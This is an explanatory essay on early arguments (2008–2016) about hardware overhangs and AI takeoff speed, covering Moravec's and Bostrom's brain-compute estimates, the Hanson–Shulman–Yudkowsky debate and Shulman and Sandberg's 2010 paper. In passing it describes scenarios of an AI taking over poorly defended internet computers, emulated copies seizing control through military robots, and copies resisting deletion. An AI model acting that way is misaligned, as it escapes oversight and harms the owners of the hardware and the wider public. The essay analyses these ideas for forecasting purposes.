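# Early Arguments for Speeding or Slowing Computing and AI to Avoid a Hardware Overhang, 2008–2016

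## What a hardware overhang is, and why writers around 2008 expected one

A hardware overhang is a surplus of computing hardware that exists when someone first writes the software for powerful artificial intelligence. If existing computers could run that software many times over, the owners of the first such AI could immediately copy it, speed it up or enlarge it. Between about 2008 and 2016, a small group of philosophers, economists and AI theorists argued that an overhang was likely and would make the arrival of powerful AI sudden. They disagreed about the remedy. Some considered slowing the improvement of computer chips, some wanted AI research to catch up with the chips sooner, and others hoped that software copies of human brains would come first.

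Suppose the first human-level AI needs 1,000 machines, and a million such machines are for sale. As soon as the program works, a rich enough buyer can run a thousand copies. If only 1,000 machines were for sale, the buyer could run only one copy until factories built another thousand. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that extra hardware could also be used to make the AI faster or intellectually more powerful, rather than to run more copies.

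*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines the term by hardware that people could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists, so the machines need not have been built for AI. In the opposite case, AI Impacts adds, the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

Which case to expect depends on what is holding AI back. AI is hardware-limited if the programs are ready, or easy to write, and developers lack only affordable computing power. They will then build it about as soon as they can pay for the machines, with little left over to run a second copy. AI is software-limited if developers have the computing power but lack the ideas, and the surplus then grows with every year of delay. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every eighteen months,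 it doubles ten times in fifteen years, a factor of 1,024. A program that arrives fifteen years after its hardware became affordable therefore starts with roughly the thousandfold surplus of the example.

Writers have never quite agreed on the vocabulary. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, uses that phrase for cases where new algorithms exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a later post, reports that researchers use several incompatible definitions, and proposes measuring an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs (the computations that produce an AI model). That newer sense concerns the hardware for making an AI, whereas the writers of 2008 to 2016 mostly meant the hardware for running one that already exists.

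### The hardware argument

The idea of an overhang grew out of an older and simpler forecast called the hardware argument. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to this argument, computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond the human brain's will be inexpensive within several decades. Somebody would then probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

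Its first premise rests on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have since used the name for processor speed too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, complained that the law's meaning was no longer clear, and suggested applying it to the computing power that a dollar buys after inflation. That version is the relevant one for an overhang, which concerns how many copies of a program someone could afford to run.

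Predicting when computers will match the brain requires an estimate of the brain's power in a computer's units. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based this estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, and repeats them ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

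The multiplication assumes that brain tissue elsewhere does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. The total works out to about 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes efficient programs that imitate the joint behaviour of a thousand neurons at a time. As a cross-check, he used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

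The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, since nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human when people were plentiful. He focused instead on when a human-equivalent "brain" would cost around $1,000. He predicted this would happen in the 2020s, with home computers reaching 100 million MIPS before 2030.

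Moravec also argued for the second premise, that the software would follow. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers, whose budgets were shrinking, kept working with machines of about 1 MIPS and made little progress. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this reading, AI had stagnated because it lacked hardware, and that shortage was ending. The history fits the claim, but it only covers machines up to 500 MIPS, a 200,000th of what Moravec thought a human-level program would need.

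Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power and calculated an upper bound from its connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps five bits. Multiplying these gives on the order of 10¹⁷ operations a second. The bounds differ a thousandfold because of redundancy, meaning brain activity that a clever program could leave out. In December 1997 the fastest computer ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Depending on whether speed doubled every twelve or every eighteen months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

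Bostrom expected researchers to create the software by learning the brain's basic principles and programming those, without copying any particular brain. Later writers call this approach neuromorphic AI. He thought the principles might be few, because the cortex looks much the same from region to region and one region can take over the work of another. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. From such findings he made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. On that guess, the software would be ready at roughly the same time as the hardware, leaving little or no overhang.

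### From the missing program to the overhang

The hardware arrived on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom wrote that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, above Moravec's figure for the brain, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he added that there had still been no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) arriving by 2033 below 50%. This was consistent with the hardware argument, which allowed decades for the software, but it didn't establish that there was an overhang. By the lower estimate for the brain, the best computer in the world could have run two or three human-level programs, but by the upper estimate it was almost 400 times too slow to run one.

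Critics had long said that the second premise was the weak one, because having fast machines does not mean knowing how to program them. Sandberg attributes this objection to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) held that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Some neuroscientists were harsher. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* reports that the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman believed such forecasters vastly underestimate the brain's complexity.

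People usually raise this objection to calm expectations, and it does give a reason to expect AI later. But it doesn't undermine the first premise. If chips keep improving while software is stuck, unused computing power accumulates. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030, and Chalmers doubted that human-level AI would come before 2040. If both were right and the program arrived in 2045, a $1,000 computer would have had at least fifteen more years of improvement. At a doubling every eighteen months, it could run a thousand human-level programs. Slower progress in software therefore implies that AI would arrive later but more suddenly. Shulman and Sandberg developed this result into a general argument that early AI would be gentler.

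In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that computing hardware had already run so far ahead of AI theory that people owned incredibly fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking. He also noted that a processor of the time carried out about two billion sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that the brain's parallelism mostly makes up for neurons' slowness, so a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster might think much faster than a person even with less total computing power than a brain. This was a guess about programs nobody had written, and a commenter on the post objected that the brain's parallelism does real computational work.

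The argument that late software would lead to a large hardware surplus depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that hardware will keep getting cheaper for decades, but Bostrom himself thought in 1998 that Moore's law had little predictive value beyond about the next fifteen years. The second is that the first working program will need fairly little computing power. Developers who lack an insight can sometimes make up for it with more computing power, and a program built that way might use most of the hardware they can afford, however late it arrives. Even then, the machines used to build the program could provide a surplus. Moravec had imagined factories where supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would do the training and then pass the finished program to any number of robots. Whoever owned such a supercomputer would already have the hardware to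 run a thousand copies, but Moravec was thinking about cheaper robots and did not pursue this consequence.

### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

These writers worried about the period just after the first human-level AI. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it the takeoff, which is "hard" or "sharp" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. The idea behind the term was published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes at the start of his paper. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the same thing. Chalmers distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which the designers become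 faster but not more intelligent.

An overhang can produce a jump without either process, since a thousand copies of an AI can do far more work than one even if no copy ever improves. It would also strengthen both processes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. In his scenario, the AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough to rent more, and carries out the same plan much faster. He granted that ten thousand times the computing power might make improvement only ten times faster. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online how fast AI could improve itself, and one point at issue was how much a surplus of machines would help.

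### Changing the order of arrival

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had argued that banning a technology, as someone who fears a sharp takeoff might want to do, seldom works. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, he wrote, people will probably develop it sooner or later, because no ban can be fully effective in a world of many independent powers. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and so perhaps which arrives first. He called the policy that follows from this differential technological development and defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while hastening beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

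In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks the passage dismisses bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have halted or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any outright prohibition. He also doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into the dangerous and the protective. Bostrom's own 2002 list supports his doubt. It included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, since it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nielsen replies that it could just as well help the attackers more. Computer chips are hard to sort for the same reason, because the same chips serve every purpose, including research on making AI safe.

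The technologies that could be sped up or slowed down to address the overhang are computer chips, AI research, and whole brain emulation. AI research here means the search for the missing programs. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running it as software, closely enough that it thinks and works as the original did. Sandberg mentions all three as possible responses to a late and sudden AI, but doubts that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

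When AI is limited by software, faster research shrinks the overhang and faster chips enlarge it. In the earlier example, a program arrives fifteen years after its hardware became affordable, and a thousand copies can run. If better-funded research brings the program forward by three years, only 256 copies can run. If instead chips improve faster over those fifteen years, doubling every twelve months, the program arrives at the same time but about 33,000 copies can run. When AI is limited by hardware, faster chips bring the AI itself forward and leave little surplus. Slowing research lets an overhang grow, while slowing chips keeps it small, so a proposal to "slow down AI" has to specify which to slow. Anyone who wants to delay AI also has to know which of the two is holding it up. Chips and research are not fully independent, because cheaper computing also lets researchers run larger experiments,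 which may bring the missing ideas sooner.

Emulation needs fast computers, good scanners and extensive neuroscience. It can require far more computing power than a program that borrows only the brain's principles. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at the level of detail then planned by Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly 100,000 times the record at the time. Emulation is therefore more likely than such a program to arrive as soon as the hardware allows, with little surplus computing power. Sandberg thought more work on scanning and neuroscience could speed up emulation immediately, but he warned that if the neuroscience was finished last, emulation would have a hardware overhang of its own. AI developers might also use discoveries from an unfinished emulation project, in which case money meant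 for emulation would have sped up AI.

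## The 2008 debate between Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson described on the blog Overcoming Bias how he expected the first whole brain emulations to reach the market. He was answering Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event both men called "foom". Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Much of the argument concerned what the first successful project could do with existing computers.

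### Hanson's market for emulations

In his post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argued that exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But he thought nobody able to direct a trillion dollars would stake it on a project with a 1% chance of success. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to build an emulation, so he expected rivals to copy the successful one quickly. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

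The first emulation might cost far more to run than a person earns. The project would try to make it cheaper by simplifying the simulation, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. Some project would start selling emulations once they cost substantially less than the workers in some profession, adjusting for speed. Selling would risk leaking the technology to rivals, but the revenue would probably be too large to resist. Winning over regulators and customers might take months or years.

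In this story the leader gets very rich without taking over the world. Its home country might become as dominant as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, and the world economy would settle into faster growth, as it did after farming and industry arrived. Hanson expected this mainly because information leaks. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not acquire the innovations in human brains. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could imitate them.

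Hanson also pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools meant to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominance. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because he thought it treated Engelbart's mouse as if it were a bigger prefrontal cortex. The Engelbart case shows that a head start in tools may not last, but his team could not copy its engineers the way software can be copied.

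### Shulman's equation

That ability to copy engineers was Shulman's starting point. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, began at the moment when an emulation costs less to run than the wages it can earn. From then on, he argued, the cheapest engineers a project can get are its own emulations. It can run a copy of a good engineer at high speed until the copy has mastered the subject, and then duplicate that copy many times. Experts stop being scarce, and only hardware limits how many can work on improving the emulation software. To describe how fast the software would then improve, Shulman defined three quantities:

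- The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of emulations.
- The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware available to the project.
- The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Multiplying *h* by *e* gives the number of emulated researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year to the stock every year. Efficiency depends on what researchers have learned so far, so *e* is a function of *s*. The stock therefore grows at the rate

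ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman treated the amount of hardware, *h*, as fixed in the short run. He wrote that steady doubling would require a different, very specific function *e* for each value of *h*. Much less hardware would slow self-improvement to a crawl, and ten times more would produce an immediate explosion of improvement. He gave no numbers, and a commenter asked for someone to explain the passage using equations.

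Suppose that efficiency *e* is proportional to knowledge *s*. The project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and can run 1,000 emulated researchers, who add 1,000 researcher-years a year, or 10% of the stock. As the stock grows, the same hardware can run more researchers, so the growth compounds, and knowledge and efficiency both double every ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 years. With a hundred times as much hardware, the project starts with 100,000 researchers, the growth rate rises to 1,000% a year, and the doubling time falls to ln 2 ÷ 10 = 0.069 years, or 25 days. A hardware overhang could supply that hundredfold increase, although Shulman didn't use that term.

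The outcome is quite different if efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, for example with the square root of *s*, so that researchers need four times the knowledge to double the efficiency. On the original hardware, the first doubling of efficiency takes 20 years and the second takes 40. With a hundred times the hardware, they take 73 and 146 days, and the third takes 292. Progress is still fast by ordinary standards, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, whereas growth keeps compounding in the proportional case.

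Hanson had allowed the leading project a lead of about a year. In that time the better-equipped project would make its emulations about 22,000 times as efficient if *e* is proportional to *s*, but only six times as efficient if *e* follows the square root of *s*. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how *e* relates to *s*, for which he had no data. He pointed out that a few thousand human researchers must still have been making substantial progress when emulations became cheap enough to do the work, but this doesn't establish how long that progress would last. Hanson's guess implies a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If the easy savings amount to a factor of a thousand, and each doubling takes 25 days, the better-equipped project would achieve them all in a little over eight months, within the one-year lead.

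The equation lacks the threshold that Shulman described. In his summary, diminishing returns may use up each gain when the hardware base is small, whereas positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion when it is large. In the equation, multiplying *h* by a hundred only makes the same course of events run a hundred times faster, whatever the function *e* is. Diminishing returns would set in at the same level of knowledge, which the larger project would reach sooner. The speed still matters a great deal, since rivals and governments would have less time to react.

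The model also assumes that only total researcher-years matter, so 100,000 researchers working for five weeks achieve about as much as 10,000 working for a year. That ignores serial bottlenecks, which are research steps that more people or machines working in parallel cannot shorten. Shulman had a partial answer, because he expected emulations to run perhaps a thousand times faster than people. That would shorten long chains of reasoning, but not the wait for a chip factory. Test runs of new designs would also take up hardware that could otherwise run researchers. On the other hand, holding *h* fixed leaves out the extra machines a successful project could buy.

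### Where the hardware would come from

Shulman wrote that a government could give its project a large fraction of the nation's server farms. Since an emulation would cost less than a highly paid worker, he thought many millions of copies could run immediately. But if a copy costs $100,000 a year to run, ten million copies would cost a trillion dollars a year, so his conclusion also requires either that emulations already be far cheaper than the workers or that the country own an enormous amount of computing. The example above needs only 100,000 copies, which would cost $10 billion a year at the same price.

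Shulman thought governments would seize the technology from any private firm known to have it. A firm that escaped notice could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, and spend the profits on more computing. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. It could prove anonymously that it had a working emulation by producing a long, original text immediately after a request.

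Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. He replied that an advantage in making emulations brings in money, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research done. Hanson then invoked opportunity cost. If outsiders would pay $50,000 a year to rent an emulated engineer, the firm gives up $50,000 a year by keeping that engineer in-house, however little the engineer costs to run. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed on the capital markets.

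These replies work if the leader sells or rents out its emulations, because rivals can then hire the same researchers at the same price. In Shulman's scenario, the project keeps its emulations to itself for a while, so even a rival with plenty of capital still has to hire humans. Shulman thought a firm would have good reason to wait, because selling early would end its monopoly and a better product would be worth far more. Hanson thought firms would find the early revenue irresistible. Neither had evidence about how a firm in that position would behave.

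Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether copies would cooperate. In the comments, Shulman described a national project that scans a few loyal experts, tests the copies exhaustively and restores them regularly from saved versions so that their values don't drift. With control of military robots and billions of person-years of research, the copies could set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Hanson doubted that copies would be so cooperative, since twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. He expected projects to choose people to scan mainly for sanity and earning power.

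In a second post, Shulman turned this objection against Hanson. Hanson's market would drive most emulations' wages down to the cost of running them, so an emulation that fell behind could not pay for its hardware and would lose it. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, on Google's servers. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows it, offer to do the work more cheaply. If the Alices would resist deletion, the humans who own the hardware are not safe. If owners can make populations of copies accept deletion, they can also make them obedient enough to build a singleton. The dilemma is a serious problem for Hanson's peaceful market, though it holds only if no law or welfare system would keep the Alices running.

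Miller's post *Billion Dollar Bots* described the first emulation arriving with no hardware surplus. Hardware and software can partly replace each other, he argued, so the first emulation might come early and run on very expensive machines. A group with $300 million that needed only a thousand hours of computing could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times. The emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then expect, years in advance, that Moore's law would make emulations cheap. Miller feared that this warning would start a race. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer slower development to make sure emulations were safe, yet each would do better by taking large risks to win.

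### Yudkowsky and the word "overhang"

The earliest known use of "overhang" in this sense appears to be in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Yudkowsky posted on 1 December 2008. He listed "resource overhangs" among the reasons an AI's progress might not be smooth. He explained that resources normally grow bit by bit through reinvestment, but in an overhang they sit like a big bucket behind a locked door, and whoever unlocks the door can take them all at once. He said he had not raised the point before, and since he explained it, he evidently didn't expect readers to know the term. The next day, in *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote "hardware overhang" without defining it.

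Yudkowsky used the word "overhang" more broadly than later writers did. AI Impacts' definition concerns how many powerful AI systems existing hardware could run, while his could cover anything an AI might suddenly get more of. *Hard Takeoff* contains three examples. The first is other people's computers, which an AI might take over or rent. The second is the speed of processors that nobody knew how to use for thinking, so that getting AI right could cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt". The third is experimental data from which humans have not drawn all the conclusions they could.

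Yudkowsky was also less interested in copies than Shulman was. He observed that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Similarly, a thousand scientists who talk to each other do not equal one scientist who has read everything and can connect it all in one head. He therefore expected extra hardware to help most when it enlarged a single mind. Brains in the human line grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. This comparison shows how quickly hardware could grow, but it gives little indication of how much smarter the AI would become. Yudkowsky thought that better software had mattered far more than brain size in human evolution.

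Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect a sudden takeoff that did not depend on idle hardware. He argued that one improvement can open the way to the next, as farming led to trade, debt records and then writing, and that a single insight, such as calculus, can make many problems easier. He considered recursion the most important argument. This was his version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI rewrites the procedures it thinks with.

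Yudkowsky explained the last idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. If each split causes on average 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out. The reactor reached 1.0006, which is enough for the reaction to keep growing, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. He suggested asking how many further improvements each of an AI's improvements leads to on average. Far more computing power might let an AI get more out of each improvement, and so raise that number from below one to above one. Shulman's equation has no such tipping point, since any efficiency gain adds to the growth, so the two men were relying on different mechanisms.

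### Objections to the jolt

Readers of *Hard Takeoff* challenged its claim that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. Yudkowsky had said that he could not predict a takeoff mathematically, so one reader asked how he could rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky compared a takeoff at human speed to a keyhole. He thought an AI was unlikely to hit such a narrow range, because most possible speeds are much slower or much faster than people find convenient. The reader answered that AI begins on a human timescale anyway, because humans build its parts and do the early work of improving it. That is a good reason to expect a slow start, but it doesn't settle how fast progress would be once the AI takes over the research.

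Another reader suspected that a working AI would consist of a small program, which people would already have optimised well, and a vast number of learned connections. The AI could improve the program only a little and might find the connections too tangled to redesign. This objection weakens the argument from recursive self-improvement but not the argument from hardware, since the tangled connections would be no harder to copy.

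In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new concepts are easy to invent and that people should show they are useful on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence near at hand usually fits several theories. His example was Moravec, who had worked hard on estimating the brain's computing power but much less on whether an AI would need the same amount. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's 1988 calculations implied AI by about 2008, and the supercomputers of 2008 were larger than Moravec had predicted. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's own argument for a sudden jolt, because he thought a mid-sized cluster would be enough for fast, high-grade thinking, and no working program existed to check that estimate against.

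Hanson also doubted that "getting AI right" was a single event. In a 2010 post that the book includes, he compared minds to cities. He argued that cities work by getting many details right, so nobody expects a deep theory of cities to suddenly produce one vastly better than New York. He expected minds to improve just as gradually. If so, developers would learn to use the idle hardware a little at a time, without a sudden jump in AI capability.

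Yudkowsky conceded a version of this on 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He wrote that programmers with only partial insight might build an AI that could not redesign itself and that already used huge amounts of the available hardware. Adding a hundred times as much hardware would then not set off a takeoff, and the AI might reach average human ability fairly smoothly as its makers improved it. He thought this less likely than a sudden takeoff, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened.

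A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, developed the objection. If spare computers are useful to an AI, its makers should have used them while it was still below human level. One answer is that the AI suddenly becomes able to use them, but the commenter pointed out that the overhang cannot explain this sudden ability. A better answer is that a human-level AI can earn or steal resources that its makers never had. The AI in *Hard Takeoff* got its extra computers this way, so the objection does not defeat this part of Yudkowsky's argument unless the makers had already bought or rented most of what was available.

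The same post of 3 December took up Hanson's point about leaks. AI programs of the time were so different from one another that they could hardly exchange anything they had learned, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the AI that made them. He added that cheap computing would strengthen this tendency, because a project with plenty of it can share raw data and let its own system do the learning. A hardware surplus might therefore help several projects equally and still make them less dependent on each other. Hanson had wanted a reason to think future innovations would spread less easily than past ones, and Yudkowsky gave a specific one, though it was based on the AI programs of 2008.

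### What the debaters wanted done

None of the three drew a conclusion about speeding up or slowing down computing. Hanson thought people who wanted to reduce inequality from emulations should look at culture, competing standards, marketing and regulation. Shulman wanted to avoid an arms race, which he said required either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties. Yudkowsky wanted the first AI's makers to understand intelligence well enough to build it with safe goals. Years earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of more destructive technologies, but his argument for haste did not involve idle hardware.

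Miller came closest to the later proposals when he described two militaries that would both be better off if everyone slowed down, but he meant slowing work on emulations, not on the chips they would run on. Shulman's equation does suggest a reason to care about the chips, because if less hardware exists when cheap emulations arrive, the software improves more slowly and other people have longer to respond. In 2008, however, Shulman took the world's supply of hardware as given and asked only how a project could obtain it.

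## Shulman and Sandberg, 2010: why an early arrival would be gradual and a late one sudden

Two years after the debate, Shulman and Sandberg asked how large the world's supply of computers would be when the first human-level AI arrived. They concluded that if human-level AI comes early, the takeoff will probably be slower and more predictable than if it comes late. They presented the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010, and Sandberg summarised it the day after the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*. Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky also worked.

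### Two timetables for the hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg began by examining other people's argument that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. The paper's abstract and Sandberg's post give different dates for this. In the abstract, programmers need up to two decades after the hardware becomes cheap, and human-level AI exists before 2060. In the post, human-level processors are cheap by about 2040, programmers need up to thirty years, and an intelligence explosion follows by 2070. Both versions are consistent with cheap hardware around 2040, so they differ mainly in how long the software takes. Neither date was Shulman and Sandberg's own forecast.

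Sandberg found most of the argument believable but doubted that software would soon follow hardware. He thought cheap human-level hardware "pretty plausible", and the optimism of the chip industry's latest roadmap had amazed him. He also found it moderately plausible that human-level AI would cause an intelligence explosion, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research.

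Chips keep improving while programmers search for the software for human-level AI. Suppose that a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every two years. It then buys 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much after twenty years and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as much after thirty. If the software arrives twenty years after a project could first afford one human-level computer, the same budget pays for running about 1,000 copies, or about 33,000 if it arrives after thirty years. People used the hardware argument to predict when AI would come, but it also implies a large overhang if the software takes as long as the argument allows. Vinge, one of the argument's proponents, had reason to expect this. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that devising the software would probably involve many false starts and much experimentation.

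### What faster computers had done for AI

Much of the Munich talk was about how far hardware improvements had advanced AI. Sandberg reported that in many fields the connection was weak but real. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger datasets and evolve new algorithms automatically. Computing had also helped a larger number of clever people get computer science degrees and invent things. But better software often produced bigger jumps than better hardware. According to Sandberg, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

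That comparison is loose because nobody has a scale for measuring how many times machine intelligence has grown. Moravec had also observed that AI researchers were still using machines of about 1 MIPS in 1990, so their programs did not benefit from much of the early growth in hardware. The billionfold figure shows that the existence of fast computers does not by itself produce AI, but it is weaker evidence of what AI researchers could have done with those computers.

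A figure from outside AI supports the claim about software more precisely. In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers reported that a benchmark problem in production planning had become 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. LessWrong cites this example in its entry on computing overhang. But researchers could measure every gain because production planning is an exactly stated mathematical problem, and nobody had a comparable statement of what a generally intelligent program should do.

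Sandberg inferred from evidence of this kind that serial bottlenecks were holding AI back. The necessary algorithmic inventions are rare, and he doubted that larger research communities produce them much faster. He thought that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to see the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. If these bottlenecks set the pace, progress towards AI will be slow and intermittent, and possibly unpredictable.

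Later economic models include a similar effect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "stepping on toes" to mean that each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the one before. If, for example, research speed rose with the square root of the number of researchers, Sandberg's team of 10,000 would work only 3.2 times as fast as the team of 1,000, and the twentyfold growth in computer science since 1970 would have made research about 4.5 times as fast.

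### The first AI and the hardware around it

If AI is hardware-limited, Sandberg argued, the first one should need nearly all the computing power researchers can afford. He imagined a project running on a future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was developing for an American weapons laboratory. Such a project would have little computing power left for a second copy. Its takeoff would have to wait for more hardware, so at first it would grow "just" at the pace of Moore's law. With a doubling every two years, one copy becomes two after two years and 32 after ten. If AI is software-limited, the project instead starts with a thousand copies, or with a much faster or larger version.

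Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one.

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel accepted part of this reasoning in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), a reply to a list of possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted to an email group. They wrote that if the first AI needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds more, but probably not a million within a couple of years. They imagined that an AI on expensive, unusual hardware with slow-moving owners might take five years to double its intelligence, while one made from open-source software and ordinary computers might take two months.

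Loosemore and Goertzel chose those durations as illustrations and did not derive them from a model. But their point about building more machines also weakens Sandberg's early case. They expected governments to pour money into a working prototype, as the United States did into the Apollo programme. If that money bought even a hundred supercomputers in two years, the number of copies would grow far faster than Moore's law predicts for a *fixed* budget. So an early takeoff would be gradual only if the project was already spending close to what anyone would pay.

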